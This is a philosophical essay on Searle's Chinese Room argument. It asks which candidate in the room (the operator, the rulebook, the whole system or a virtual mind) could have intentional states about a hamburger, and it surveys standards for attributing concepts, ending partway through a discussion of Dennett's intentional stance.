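# Intentional States in the Chinese Room: Who Could Have Them, and How to Test Whether a System Links Words to Concepts

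## The Chinese Room and what it means for a state to be about something

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language simply by running a program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In the thought experiment, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows written instructions to produce Chinese answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man does not understand what he writes, and that a computer running the same program would not either.

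Much of the argument since then has been about the word "understand", which people use in many ways. A narrower question is clearer. Some of the answers leaving the room concern a hamburger, but does anything in the room have a state of mind about a hamburger?

### The scenario

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He cannot read it and is not sure he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with English instructions for matching its symbols to the earlier ones and for handing back certain Chinese shapes. Searle calls the rules "formal" because he can identify every symbol by its shape alone, without knowing what it means.

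The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the shapes the man hands back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the program". The man never hears these names. Below, "the operator" means the man, and "the rulebook" means the written instructions and data, which do nothing until somebody follows them.

The same people also give the operator stories and questions in English, and he answers as any native speaker would. After he practices and the programmers improve the rules, his Chinese answers become just as good, and nobody reading both sets of answers could tell that he speaks only English.

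Searle left the English half of the set-up out of a short summary he wrote in 1999, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes. The English half matters, though, because it makes the operator his own control. He knows what hamburgers are, both when he answers in English and when he copies out the Chinese character for "hamburger". He doesn't understand the character because nothing connects it to what he knows.

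Later versions of the Chinese Room require more of the rulebook. In the 1980 version, the operator answers questions about a story supplied in advance. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990), someone passes in symbols that mean "What's your favorite color?", and the operator returns symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green. That rulebook has to handle open conversation, which is much harder than answering questions about a given story.

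### The program Searle had in view

The original topic was lunch because Searle was writing about a real program. Roger Schank's group at Yale had built SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, to answer questions about short stories. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes it as a model of the processes in story understanding, based on scripts. A script is everyday knowledge about a common situation that varies little, such as eating in a restaurant, taking a bus or paying bills. It lists the usual acts in order and has slots for the people and things involved. The program matches a story's sentences to the script, fills the slots, and uses the script to supply details the story left out.

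In one demonstration story, John asks for a hot dog, learns there are none, orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves. The story does not mention sitting or eating. SAM printed "Probably" when asked whether John sat down, and printed that the hamburger was overdone when asked why he did not eat it.

Searle uses a similar pair of stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the other, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no to the first story and yes to the second, though neither mentions eating. Schank's machines could print the same answers. The Chinese Room puts a man in place of the machine's processor, which is why one of his batches is called "a script". Searle added that his argument did not depend on the details of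 SAM and would apply to any Turing machine simulation of a mental phenomenon, meaning any simulation a computer could run.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge", but he explained that by "understand" he meant that the program could build a linked causal chain of conceptualizations representing what took place. By 2015 he held that no computer can understand what you tell it. So some of the original disagreement was over the meaning of "understand", and the rest was over Searle's question of whether SAM understood "hamburger" in the same sense as its users.

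### The narrow argument

Searle argued against what he called Strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other cognitive states, and that the program thereby explains human cognition. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his case against Strong AI in this form:

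1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore Strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because Strong AI requires that running the program be enough for understanding Chinese. If the operator learned Chinese some other way, such as from a phrasebook, that would not help Strong AI. The argument is vulnerable where it moves from "any computing system" in the first premise to "I" in the second. It succeeds only if the operator is the system that runs the program, and many critics reply that he is only one part of it.

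Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. Searle thought that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines, and he allowed that creatures with different chemistry might think too. He denied only that a program is sufficient for thinking by itself. The three lines above don't rule out that a particular computer has states about hamburgers because of something other than its program. Searle also asserted that a programmed computer's understanding is "zero", no better than an adding machine's. That conclusion requires the further claim that the computer has nothing relevant that the operator lacks. He made this claim, but it is much easier to dispute than the point that you cannot infer understanding from the program alone.

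### From syntax to semantics

Four years later Searle offered a more general argument. He gave it on BBC Radio 4 on 14 November 1984, in the lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, and in print in the chapter *Can Computers Think?* (1984). Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols mean. The premises he used were:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
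2. Computer programs are entirely defined by their formal, or syntactical, structure.
3. Minds have mental contents; specifically, they have semantic contents.

It follows, he wrote, that no computer program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind. (His list also had a premise that brains cause minds, which he needed only for later conclusions.)

The thought experiment is meant to support the premise about syntax and semantics. The operator has all the necessary syntax but, for Chinese, no semantics. But Searle was inconsistent about how much support the premise needs. In *Can Computers Think?* he calls it a conceptual truth and says that the room reminds us of something we knew all along. In 1990 he first says that the room "demonstrated" it, then a few lines later says that at one level it is true by definition.

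I think one sentence is being used to make two claims. The first is that the shape of a symbol does not settle what it means, which is hard to deny. Searle gives a good example in which the bored operator decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in at the window reads them as stock market predictions. The shapes fit all of these readings. The second claim is that running a program does not give a physical system meaningful states, and this is not true by definition. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated the gap between the two claims with a parody reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

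Searle's answer to this kind of point was that a running computer does have physical powers, but they belong to the material it is made of, which Strong AI holds to be irrelevant. He wrote that the symbols, as symbols, have only the power to bring about the program's next step. His opponents can fairly dispute that this is so little, since they think a mind consists of a great many such steps organised in the right way. Definitions will not settle the dispute, so the stronger claim has to rely on the Chinese Room thought experiment, and it then has the same weakness as the narrow argument.

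### Aboutness, content and concepts

Searle defines intentionality as the feature some mental states have of being about something, either a thing, such as a hamburger, or a situation, such as the hamburger being burnt. The term has no special connection to doing things on purpose. A belief that the coffee is cold and a wish for a hamburger have intentionality, just as an intention to leave the restaurant does.

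States of this kind are intentional states. The operator has many of them. He believes that this squiggle goes after that one, wants to finish the page, and remembers which basket he used last. So the room contains intentionality, which nobody disputes. But while some of the operator's states are about the burnt hamburger when he reads the story in English, none need be when he works on the Chinese version.

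The content of a state is what the state is about and how it represents that thing. If the operator reads in English that the hamburger arrived burnt, he may believe it, doubt it or find it funny, but the content is the same in each case. Content also determines what would make a belief true or fulfil a wish. It does not depend on any particular string of symbols, since a reader of Chinese and a reader of English can believe the same thing about the same meal. A state can also be about something that never existed, as when readers think about the hamburger in Searle's story.

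A concept is a constituent of such thoughts, and its name is written here in capitals. HAMBURGER is part of the belief that the hamburger was burnt, the wish for another one, and the inference that a man who stormed out probably did not eat his. Someone who has the concept can use it to sort things, draw conclusions and decide what to do. Theories differ widely on how much of this a system must be able to do before it counts as having the concept.

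Philosophers also distinguish between derived and original intentionality, according to where the aboutness comes from. The slip of paper that leaves the room has derived intentionality, because it is about a hamburger only in the sense that people who read Chinese take it that way. When the operator thinks about a hamburger while reading an English story, his thought does not seem to need a reader to be about one, and philosophers call this original intentionality. For Searle, whatever aboutness a computer seems to have is all derived and belongs to the people who program and use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this division and holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours.

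### Understanding, intentionality and consciousness

People often conflate these three, and Searle sometimes does too. Understanding requires more than intentionality. In a note to the 1980 paper, Searle says that understanding implies both having intentional states and those states being true or successful, and that he is concerned there only with having them. A beginner in Chinese who takes the word for "hamburger" to mean "sausage" has a thought about what the customer ordered, but the thought is wrong. She has misunderstood the story. The operator cannot even misunderstand it, because he has no thought about what the customer ordered.

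Understanding also comes in degrees. Searle grants this, and rates his own French below his English and his German below his French. But he claims that the operator does not understand Chinese to any degree.

A state is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be in it. Consciousness can occur without aboutness, at least on Searle's definition, because he counts undirected anxiety as a mental state that is not intentional. Whether aboutness can occur without consciousness is less clear. You presumably still believe that hamburgers contain meat while you are in dreamless sleep, but you could call that belief to mind on waking, and Searle's considered view is that an intentional state must at least be able to become conscious.

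Searle's summaries of the argument changed with that view. By 2010 he was saying the Chinese Room showed that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding language. Evidence about understanding, consciousness or intentionality is therefore not automatically evidence about the other two, and a test for states about hamburgers need not be a test for experience.

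### The right symbol and the route to it

Two systems can both return the right Chinese symbol whenever the answer is "hamburger". One looks up each question in a list of prepared replies. In the other, the question causes an inner state that stands for hamburgers, and the reply depends on that state. How do the two systems differ, and how could anyone tell which is which?

The second system has concept linkage, meaning that it produces its responses to a word through an inner state that represents what the word stands for. This is a working definition, not an established term. The closest idea in the literature on the room is probably William Rapaport's long-held view that understanding consists in linking symbols, such as Chinese words, to concepts that are also symbols in the system.

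The operator shows why the definition mentions a route. He has the concept HAMBURGER and gives the correct Chinese output, but he has no concept linkage for the Chinese word because the concept plays no part in producing that output. The concept does play a part when he responds to the English word.

SAM is a harder case because its answers did pass through an inner structure, which its programmers had set up to stand for customers, meals and bills. SAM had a modest form of concept linkage in 1975 if that structure represented hamburgers. It had none if the structure only carried a label that the programmers could read, because then any aboutness came from them. The answer depends on what it takes for an inner state to represent something, and on whose state it is.

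## Which thing in the room is being asked about

People who argue about whether the Chinese Room understands Chinese are often talking about different things. Schank had switched between two of them before Searle wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of Schank's 1978 paper attributes understanding to a computer, while the text attributes it to the program. A computer is a machine and a program is a set of instructions, so what is true of one may not be true of the other.

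The room has at least four candidates for having a state about the burnt hamburger: the operator, the rulebook, the whole system and a virtual mind. The whole system is the operator, the rulebook, the operator's notes and the store of symbols working together. A virtual mind would be a mind that the running program brings about, distinct from both the operator and the physical system.

### The operator

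The operator has intentional states, so the question is what they are about. Suppose he receives a slip with a question in Chinese about whether the man in the story ate his hamburger. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook and copies out characters that mean "No, he did not". He intends to copy those shapes, but not to say that the man did not eat, because he has no idea that the slip is about a man or food.

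You can find the content of an intention by asking what would count as carrying it out. If the rulebook has a misprint and the operator, copying it faithfully, hands out the characters for "Yes, he ate it", the answer is false, but he has done what he set out to do. If he miscopies a character and by luck produces a different sentence that is also true of the story, he has failed, though a reader outside would see nothing wrong. So the only mistakes he can make are about shapes and rules.

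The people outside describe the same pen strokes as answering a question. Alan Turing had already separated the two descriptions in 1948, when he wrote of a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out written steps by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the strings he writes down are moves. Spectators who set the moves out on a board might decide that someone in the room plays very well, even though the person writing them never meant to threaten a bishop.

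The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* records the objection that the symbols on the operator's desk have meanings because they are Chinese inscriptions, so his work with them is meaningful too, whether he knows it or not. Searle replied that this meaning is only derived, and he seems to be right about the operator. A typesetter who sets a page of Hungarian without knowing the language has produced sentences about something, but he has not acquired any beliefs about it.

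Giving the operator a hint would not help much. If someone told him that the symbols are Chinese and that most of the stories are set in restaurants, he might think about hamburgers as he works and wonder which squiggle stands for them, but he would still have no concept linkage for the Chinese word. The room would then contain a state about hamburgers while producing an answer about a hamburger, but the answer would have been the same without that state.

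In discussing a variant of the room, Searle called the man "the only real locus of intentionality" in it. If that is also true of the original room, the question is settled, because only the man has intentional states of his own, and none of them are relevant to the Chinese answers. Those who propose other candidates deny, in different ways, that the man is the only one with such states.

### The rulebook

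The rulebook contains instructions and data. The instructions are in English and are about symbols, such as which shape to write when one shape follows another. The data may be about restaurants. SAM's programmers knew that customers usually sit down before they eat, and they wrote this into the script. If the rulebook's data record such facts in Chinese, someone who reads Chinese could learn them from the right page.

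So the rulebook has content about restaurants, and perhaps about hamburgers, that the operator cannot access. This content is derived, like a menu's. Nobody thinks a menu wants or believes anything, and a much longer text is no different.

Defenders of Strong AI make their claim about running programs, but the debate sometimes treats the program's text as the candidate for understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, asked in 1989 whether "the program itself" can understand. Dennett had already answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, even simple addition.

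The same distinction limits Searle's 1989 remark that formal symbols have only the meaning that someone outside the system gives them. The Encyclopedia accepts this for the symbols of formal logic, which do nothing themselves and need a logician to interpret them, but says a running computer is a less simple case because its physical states cause one another.

More interestingly, the rulebook might contain beliefs that belong to the operator, as a diary might contain beliefs that belong to its owner.

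### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some of a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the body. It compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too.

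Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked in his notebook, because the entry there does for him what memory does for her. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, the entry explains where he walks. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

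If this is right, ink on paper can be part of a belief. Clark and Chalmers do not discuss the Chinese Room, but the four features they say make Otto's case clear are easy to apply to the rulebook. The results differ for the English instructions and the restaurant data.

| Feature of Otto's case | The instructions: which shape to write | The restaurant data: what customers do |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant | Present: he consults the rulebook for every Chinese slip | Absent: he never consults it when he goes out to eat |
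| The information is directly available without difficulty | Present, though finding the right page may be slow | Absent: he can find the page but cannot read it |
| He automatically endorses what he retrieves | Present: he accepts each rule and follows it | Absent: he takes in no claim that he could endorse |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | Absent: other people wrote it | Absent: other people wrote it |

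Clark and Chalmers doubt that past endorsement is required for belief, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If it isn't required, the instructions meet the remaining criteria about as well as Otto's notebook does. There is a decent case that the operator has beliefs about which shapes follow which, including many shapes he isn't thinking about at the moment. It is harder to say whether he believes what is on pages he has never opened. Clark and Chalmers ask whether you believe what is on the page in front of you before you read it, and they offer no general answer to such puzzles. But any beliefs the operator gained in this way would be about symbols.

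The restaurant data are poor candidates for the operator's beliefs mainly because they don't work together with anything he wants or knows about restaurants. Their being on paper matters little. Otto's entry about the museum is also on paper, but it works together with everything else he wants and knows. If someone altered the restaurant data so that customers pay before they sit down, the operator would hand out some different shapes, as Twin Otto walks to a different street, but he would go on paying for his own lunch as he always has.

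Memorizing the data wouldn't help the man in the room either. He could then recite the Chinese characters at will, but he still couldn't learn anything about lunch from them. So a person can have information in his head in some form without it counting as his belief, even though information outside his head can count if Clark and Chalmers are right.

Brie Gertler draws a different conclusion from the Otto case in *Overextending the mind?* (2007). She defends a modified version of the comparison and accepts that the notebook plays a role relevantly similar to that of stored memory. But she rejects the premise that dispositional beliefs, the ones a person holds without currently thinking of them, are mental states. On her view, the mind consists only of experiences and attitudes that are occurring now. This excludes the rulebook from the mind, but it also excludes Inga's memory of the address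 until she recalls it. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this position and called it extreme, but perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief.

Even if the notebook holds a belief, Otto is the one who believes it, not the notebook. Clark and Chalmers think he is best regarded as an extended system, a biological organism coupled with outside resources. In Searle's room, the matching candidate is the operator together with his papers.

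### The whole system

The systems reply agrees with Searle that the man doesn't understand Chinese. As Searle states the reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and pencils for calculation, and banks of Chinese symbols. Supporters of the reply say the whole system understands. The philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions one after another. Nobody expects that part to know what the computer is working on.

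In "The Game", a 1961 science fiction story that Anatoly Mickevich published under the name Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student does small calculations on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes on the results. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. A supporter of the systems reply could accept every event in the story and still say that the stadium understood the sentence, though no student did.

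Searle thought this kind of claim was barely worth answering. He wrote that if a man does not understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the man plus bits of paper could. He also imagined the operator memorising the rulebook and the symbols, doing all the calculations in his head, and working outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, yet he still does not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, since it is only a part of him.

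The Encyclopedia points out that this is the Otto case in reverse. Otto keeps an ability by moving information out of his head and into a notebook. The operator moves information into his head, so he should gain any ability that the larger system had. He does not come to understand Chinese, which suggests that the larger system never understood it either. This is a better argument for Searle than his remark about bits of paper, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that the skull makes no difference. But a defender of the systems reply can agree that the skull makes no difference and say that the system still understands Chinese after the move. The defender must then deny that the operator has become the system by containing it.

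The philosopher Jack Copeland addressed this gap in a 2002 paper. Searle's original argument goes from a fact about a part, the operator, to a conclusion about the whole. That inference is not valid in general, since a waiter may never have bought a bread roll while the restaurant he works for buys hundreds a week. The memorising answer goes in the other direction, from the whole man to something inside him, which is not valid in general either. Copeland's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most people who catch one could not solve a tensor equation if asked. In the same way, something within the operator might understand Chinese while he does not.

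This logical point gives no reason to think that the system understands, but it does show that Searle needs the further premise that understanding, unlike buying bread or solving equations, must be shared by a person and the relevant part of him. Perhaps that is true, but repeating that the operator understands nothing does not help establish it.

Ned Block and David Cole argue that the operator does not become the system by memorising it. They suggest the case is more like multiple personality, with one person in the head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. We would then expect the English speaker to have no idea what the Chinese answers mean, and this ignorance is not evidence about whether the Chinese speaker understands them. Cole had laid the basis for this argument in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it incredible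 that squirting chemicals at one another added up to someone who understands English. If they thought in Chinese, that would not make Cole a Chinese speaker.

Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980, in which the man contains an English subsystem and a Chinese subsystem. He answered that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols by following rules in English. But "squiggle squiggle" is how the symbols look to the man, and saying that the Chinese subsystem knows no more about them than he does assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

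Searle made the same complaint about his opponents, with some justification. As far as he could see, their only reason to believe in a subsystem that understood Chinese was that the man had a program and gave the right answers. The thought experiment was supposed to test whether that is enough. The Encyclopedia mentions a 2009 paper by Shaffer, who agrees that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question. He defends a version on which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation in some possible worlds. That would count against the claim that a program could never give rise to understanding, but it leaves open whether any actual system understands in this way.

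Searle also argued that the systems reply proves too much. Under some description, his stomach processes information, with food as input and food products as output, and it runs any number of programs. If input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand things. Searle answered the objection that food is not information by saying that the Chinese symbols aren't information either from the operator's point of view.

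This is a problem for a systems reply that says only that the whole system understands. A defender can point out that the stomach does not answer questions about stories, keep track of who ordered what, or infer that an angry customer left no tip. But to use these differences as reasons for crediting one system with understanding and not the other, the defender has to say which of them matter for having a concept.

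Several critics think Searle has gone wrong about levels of description. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that intentional states belong to people and not to their brains. The brain makes it possible for a person to be intelligent, but calling the brain itself intelligent is a category mistake, because it credits the brain with something that belongs to the person. She also noted that the operator is a conscious agent and a computer's processor is not. The thought experiment therefore leads us to take the viewpoint of the component that carries out the steps, from which we would naturally miss the system as a whole. The philosopher John Haugeland made a related objection to the memorising answer in 2002. Searle asks what it would be like to carry out, consciously and in his own mind, the steps that are supposed to create another mind, but the relevant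 theory makes its claim about that other mind, not about Searle, who only carries out the steps.

Dennett wrote in The New York Review of Books that the claim is that the larger system has special new powers, not that it gives them to the man. He had said before that he understands English and his brain does not. Searle found this as implausible as insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Both comparisons have some merit, because some properties of a person also belong to a part and others do not. A stomach digests, for example, but it cannot owe money. Anyone who puts understanding in either group needs to give a reason.

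Searle's critics disagree about what can be said to understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese but reject his argument, wrote that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Boden and Dennett deny that even the whole brain understands English.

Taking "the whole system" literally raises another problem. The operator is part of the system, and he has the concept HAMBURGER, which he uses when he answers in English. So the system trivially contains states about hamburgers, but these don't help the systems reply because they play no part in producing the Chinese answers. To avoid crediting the system with his English, a defender of the reply has to count the operator only insofar as he carries out the steps, leaving out his memories, tastes and opinions about food. The candidate then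 looks less like a man among his papers and more like the process he is carrying out.

### The virtual mind

In the 1990 version of the room, the operator hands out an answer saying that blue is the favourite colour, though he may prefer red himself. The physical collection of man, book and baskets does not obviously have a favourite colour. If anyone has the preference for blue, it is someone other than the operator or this collection.

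The virtual mind reply says that a running system can create new agents, distinct from both the system and its parts, and that such an agent might understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two 1980 commentaries that suggest this reply, one by Marvin Minsky and the other by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. It compares these agents to characters in video games. One console may run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither set of abilities belongs to the console. The Encyclopedia also mentions generative AI systems such as ChatGPT as another model. A supporter of AI should therefore claim that running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, rather than that the computer understands Chinese.

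Tim Maudlin took up the idea in a 1989 paper that was mainly about consciousness. He remarked that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds in the same place at the same time. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that the room might be two mental systems realised in one physical space. He treats the operator as a demon who merely keeps the causal process running, and whose experiences belong to a different organisation from any experiences that accompany the Chinese answers.

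Cole has developed the reply furthest. He complains that Searle says little about the conversation. SAM's answers were all in the third person, but Searle meant his conclusion to cover any conversation, including one that would pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Cole therefore supplies some ordinary questions: how tall are you, where do you live, what did you have for breakfast, what do you think of Mao? The Chinese answers are plainly not the operator's. They do not reflect his height, his breakfast or his politics, and none of his traits affects them except his industriousness. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the operator is not the one who understands.

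He has another argument that is meant to rule out the whole system as well. Suppose one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers display one set of memories and beliefs and include a denial of knowing any Korean. The Korean answers display a different set and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Call whoever gives the Chinese answers C and whoever gives the Korean answers K. The argument then runs as follows:

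1. If the answers are to be believed, C knows no Korean and K does, so C and K are not the same.
2. If C and K were both identical with the operator, they would be identical with each other. They are not, so at least one of them is not the operator.
3. The same reasoning applies to the whole system, since there is only one of it.
4. Nothing in the case favours C over K, so neither is the operator and neither is the whole system.

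The argument works if C and K exist, but Searle denies that they do, and the answers are the only evidence for them in Cole's scenario. A novelist can write two diaries by characters who have never heard of each other. The characters differ from each other and from the novelist, but nobody infers that two extra minds exist. A defender of the virtual mind can reply that the novelist understands both diaries, while nobody in the room understands both sets of answers. This reply is fair if the program works out answers that its programmers never thought of, but poor if they wrote every answer in advance, because then they are in the novelist's position. The case for a virtual mind therefore depends on how the program produces its answers, which the scenario leaves open.

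The case also depends on which rulebook is in the room. If it is SAM's, the answers express no tastes and no memories of breakfast, and very little suggests a second person. Someone might still think that running SAM creates states about hamburgers, but those states would not amount to much of a mind.

Harnad and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have both attacked the reply. Harnad did so in a 1992 exchange titled "Virtual Symposium on Virtual Minds", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he scornfully dismisses such resorts to metaphysics. In 2002, Penrose imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with the population doing the processing. He found it very implausible that carrying out the procedure would bring with it "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that does not affect the consciousness of the person carrying it out.

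If the virtual mind reply is right, we should expect this lack of contact, so it isn't evidence against the reply. Cole's conscious neurons would not feel his understanding of English either. Penrose's doubt has more force as a demand for evidence. We know that there is a mind before we ask how a brain's neurons could produce it, whereas the room's mind is proposed to explain the answers, and Searle can say that the rulebook already explains them. Maudlin thinks that Searle never dealt with the reply adequately. Both complaints can be correct, since neither Searle nor his critics have shown whether there is a virtual mind.

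### Fodor's doubt about the room

The philosopher Jerry Fodor came to deny what everyone discussed so far has assumed, that the operator runs the program by following the rulebook. In his 1980 reply to Searle, he had agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, and had looked for what was missing in causal connections to the world. In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), he proposed that a system runs, or "instantiates", a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, without a person in between. In Searle's room, a symbol has its effect only because a man looks at it, reads a rule and decides to comply. By this stricter definition, the room does not run the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs. The room is therefore irrelevant to the claim that anything running that program in the same way as the brain can thereby speak Chinese.

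The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle's reply that Fodor's objection was perhaps the most desperate of "all the zillions of criticisms". Searle said Fodor was claiming that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to carry them out, and that Fodor had offered no argument for such an extraordinary claim.

Ordinary usage supports Searle. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers" who helped to decipher German messages without needing to know what the instructions achieved, and it would be strange to say that nobody carried out those procedures. But Fodor correctly noticed that every step in the room, unlike a step in an electronic circuit, depends on a man's understanding of English and his willingness to continue. Intentional states are therefore among the causes of every Chinese answer, though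 they are about shapes. Whether this prevents the program from running depends on whether you care only that the right steps occur in the right order, or also about what causes them. Chalmers, who regards the operator as a mere facilitator, evidently thinks the right steps in the right order are enough.

Fodor's definition would protect computers from Searle's argument, but not the room. If nothing in the room runs the program, the program can't create a virtual mind there, and the systems reply no longer gives a reason to attribute intentional states to the room. The room would contain only a man who thinks about shapes and a book that other people can read.

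### What follows from the operator's ignorance

Most people in this dispute, including Searle and defenders of the systems and virtual mind replies, agree that the operator does not understand Chinese. A few dissent, including Larry Hauser, who doubts that the operator's own report settles the matter. Searle infers from the operator's lack of understanding that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Copeland, Cole and Fodor each deny, for different reasons, that this follows.

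The choice of candidate also affects what can count as evidence. If the question is about the operator, you can ask him in English whether he knows what the story is about, and he will say that he doesn't and that he didn't know it was a story. He can't answer for a virtual mind, so you would have to question it in Chinese, and its answer would come from the very process whose understanding is in doubt. It might say that it knows what a hamburger is. Whether to believe it depends on what having the concept requires, and neither the systems reply nor the virtual mind reply includes an account of that.

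## Standards for having a concept: use, inference and ties to the world

To decide whether anything in the room has the concept HAMBURGER, you need a standard of attribution, a condition that something must meet before you credit it with a concept or an intentional state. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with people and animals in mind. Those who hold them would largely agree about the operator and the rulebook but disagree about the whole system, because they look at different facts: how well you can predict its behaviour, how its inner states affect one another, what causes those states, and where they came from.

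On some standards, the answer also depends on whether you judge the 1980 room, which answers questions about a story, or the 1990 room, which holds an open conversation.

### Predicting the system from outside

The least demanding standard ignores what is inside a system. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You take the "physical stance" when you apply the laws of physics to facts about its material. You take the "design stance" when you assume it will work as designed. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone has tampered with the clock. You take the "intentional stance" when you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to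 get what it wants.

Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires to an agent. You start by assuming that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. You also start with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort.

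On this standard, a system has beliefs if crediting it with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and no simpler method predicts it as well. The second condition rules out objects such as lecterns. Dennett points out that you could credit a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, but that would predict nothing you didn't already expect.

The main argument for the standard is that a perfect physicist who did without it would miss something real. Dennett imagines Martians who predict human behaviour particle by particle. An Earthling overhears a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict the same thing after an enormous calculation, but cannot see how the Earthling did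 it with so little information. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the patterns behind such predictions persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. If roadworks block one street, the husband takes another and still arrives with the wine. Dennett concludes that beliefs are objective facts, though only someone who uses the intentional stance can detect them.

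The operator is easy to judge. Suppose someone passes him a slip that says, in Chinese, that there is a free hamburger outside the door. If he is hungry and understands the slip, he should get up. If he has beliefs only about shapes, he will look up the squiggles and copy out a reply, which is what he does. The rulebook is in the same position as the lectern.

The whole system does better. If you treat the 1980 room as believing that the customer stormed out without eating, you will correctly predict its answers about the meal. But anyone who has read the restaurant script can predict the same answers more simply from the design stance, and can also predict where the room will go wrong, such as in a story where the waiter sits down and the customer brings him soup. Nobody could do this with the 1990 room, because its rulebook would be far too long. Treating that room as someone who likes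 blue best may be the only practical way to predict what it will say next, so on this standard it has beliefs.

Critics object that the standard counts too many things as having beliefs. Dennett says the strategy works on clams, apple trees and the thermostat, which on this view turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. Searle had attacked this idea in 1980, after the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle argued that if a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our children, the mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers. He thought any theory with this result was false, and that the difference between the mental and the nonmental had to lie in the things themselves, since otherwise an observer could count hurricanes as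 mental.

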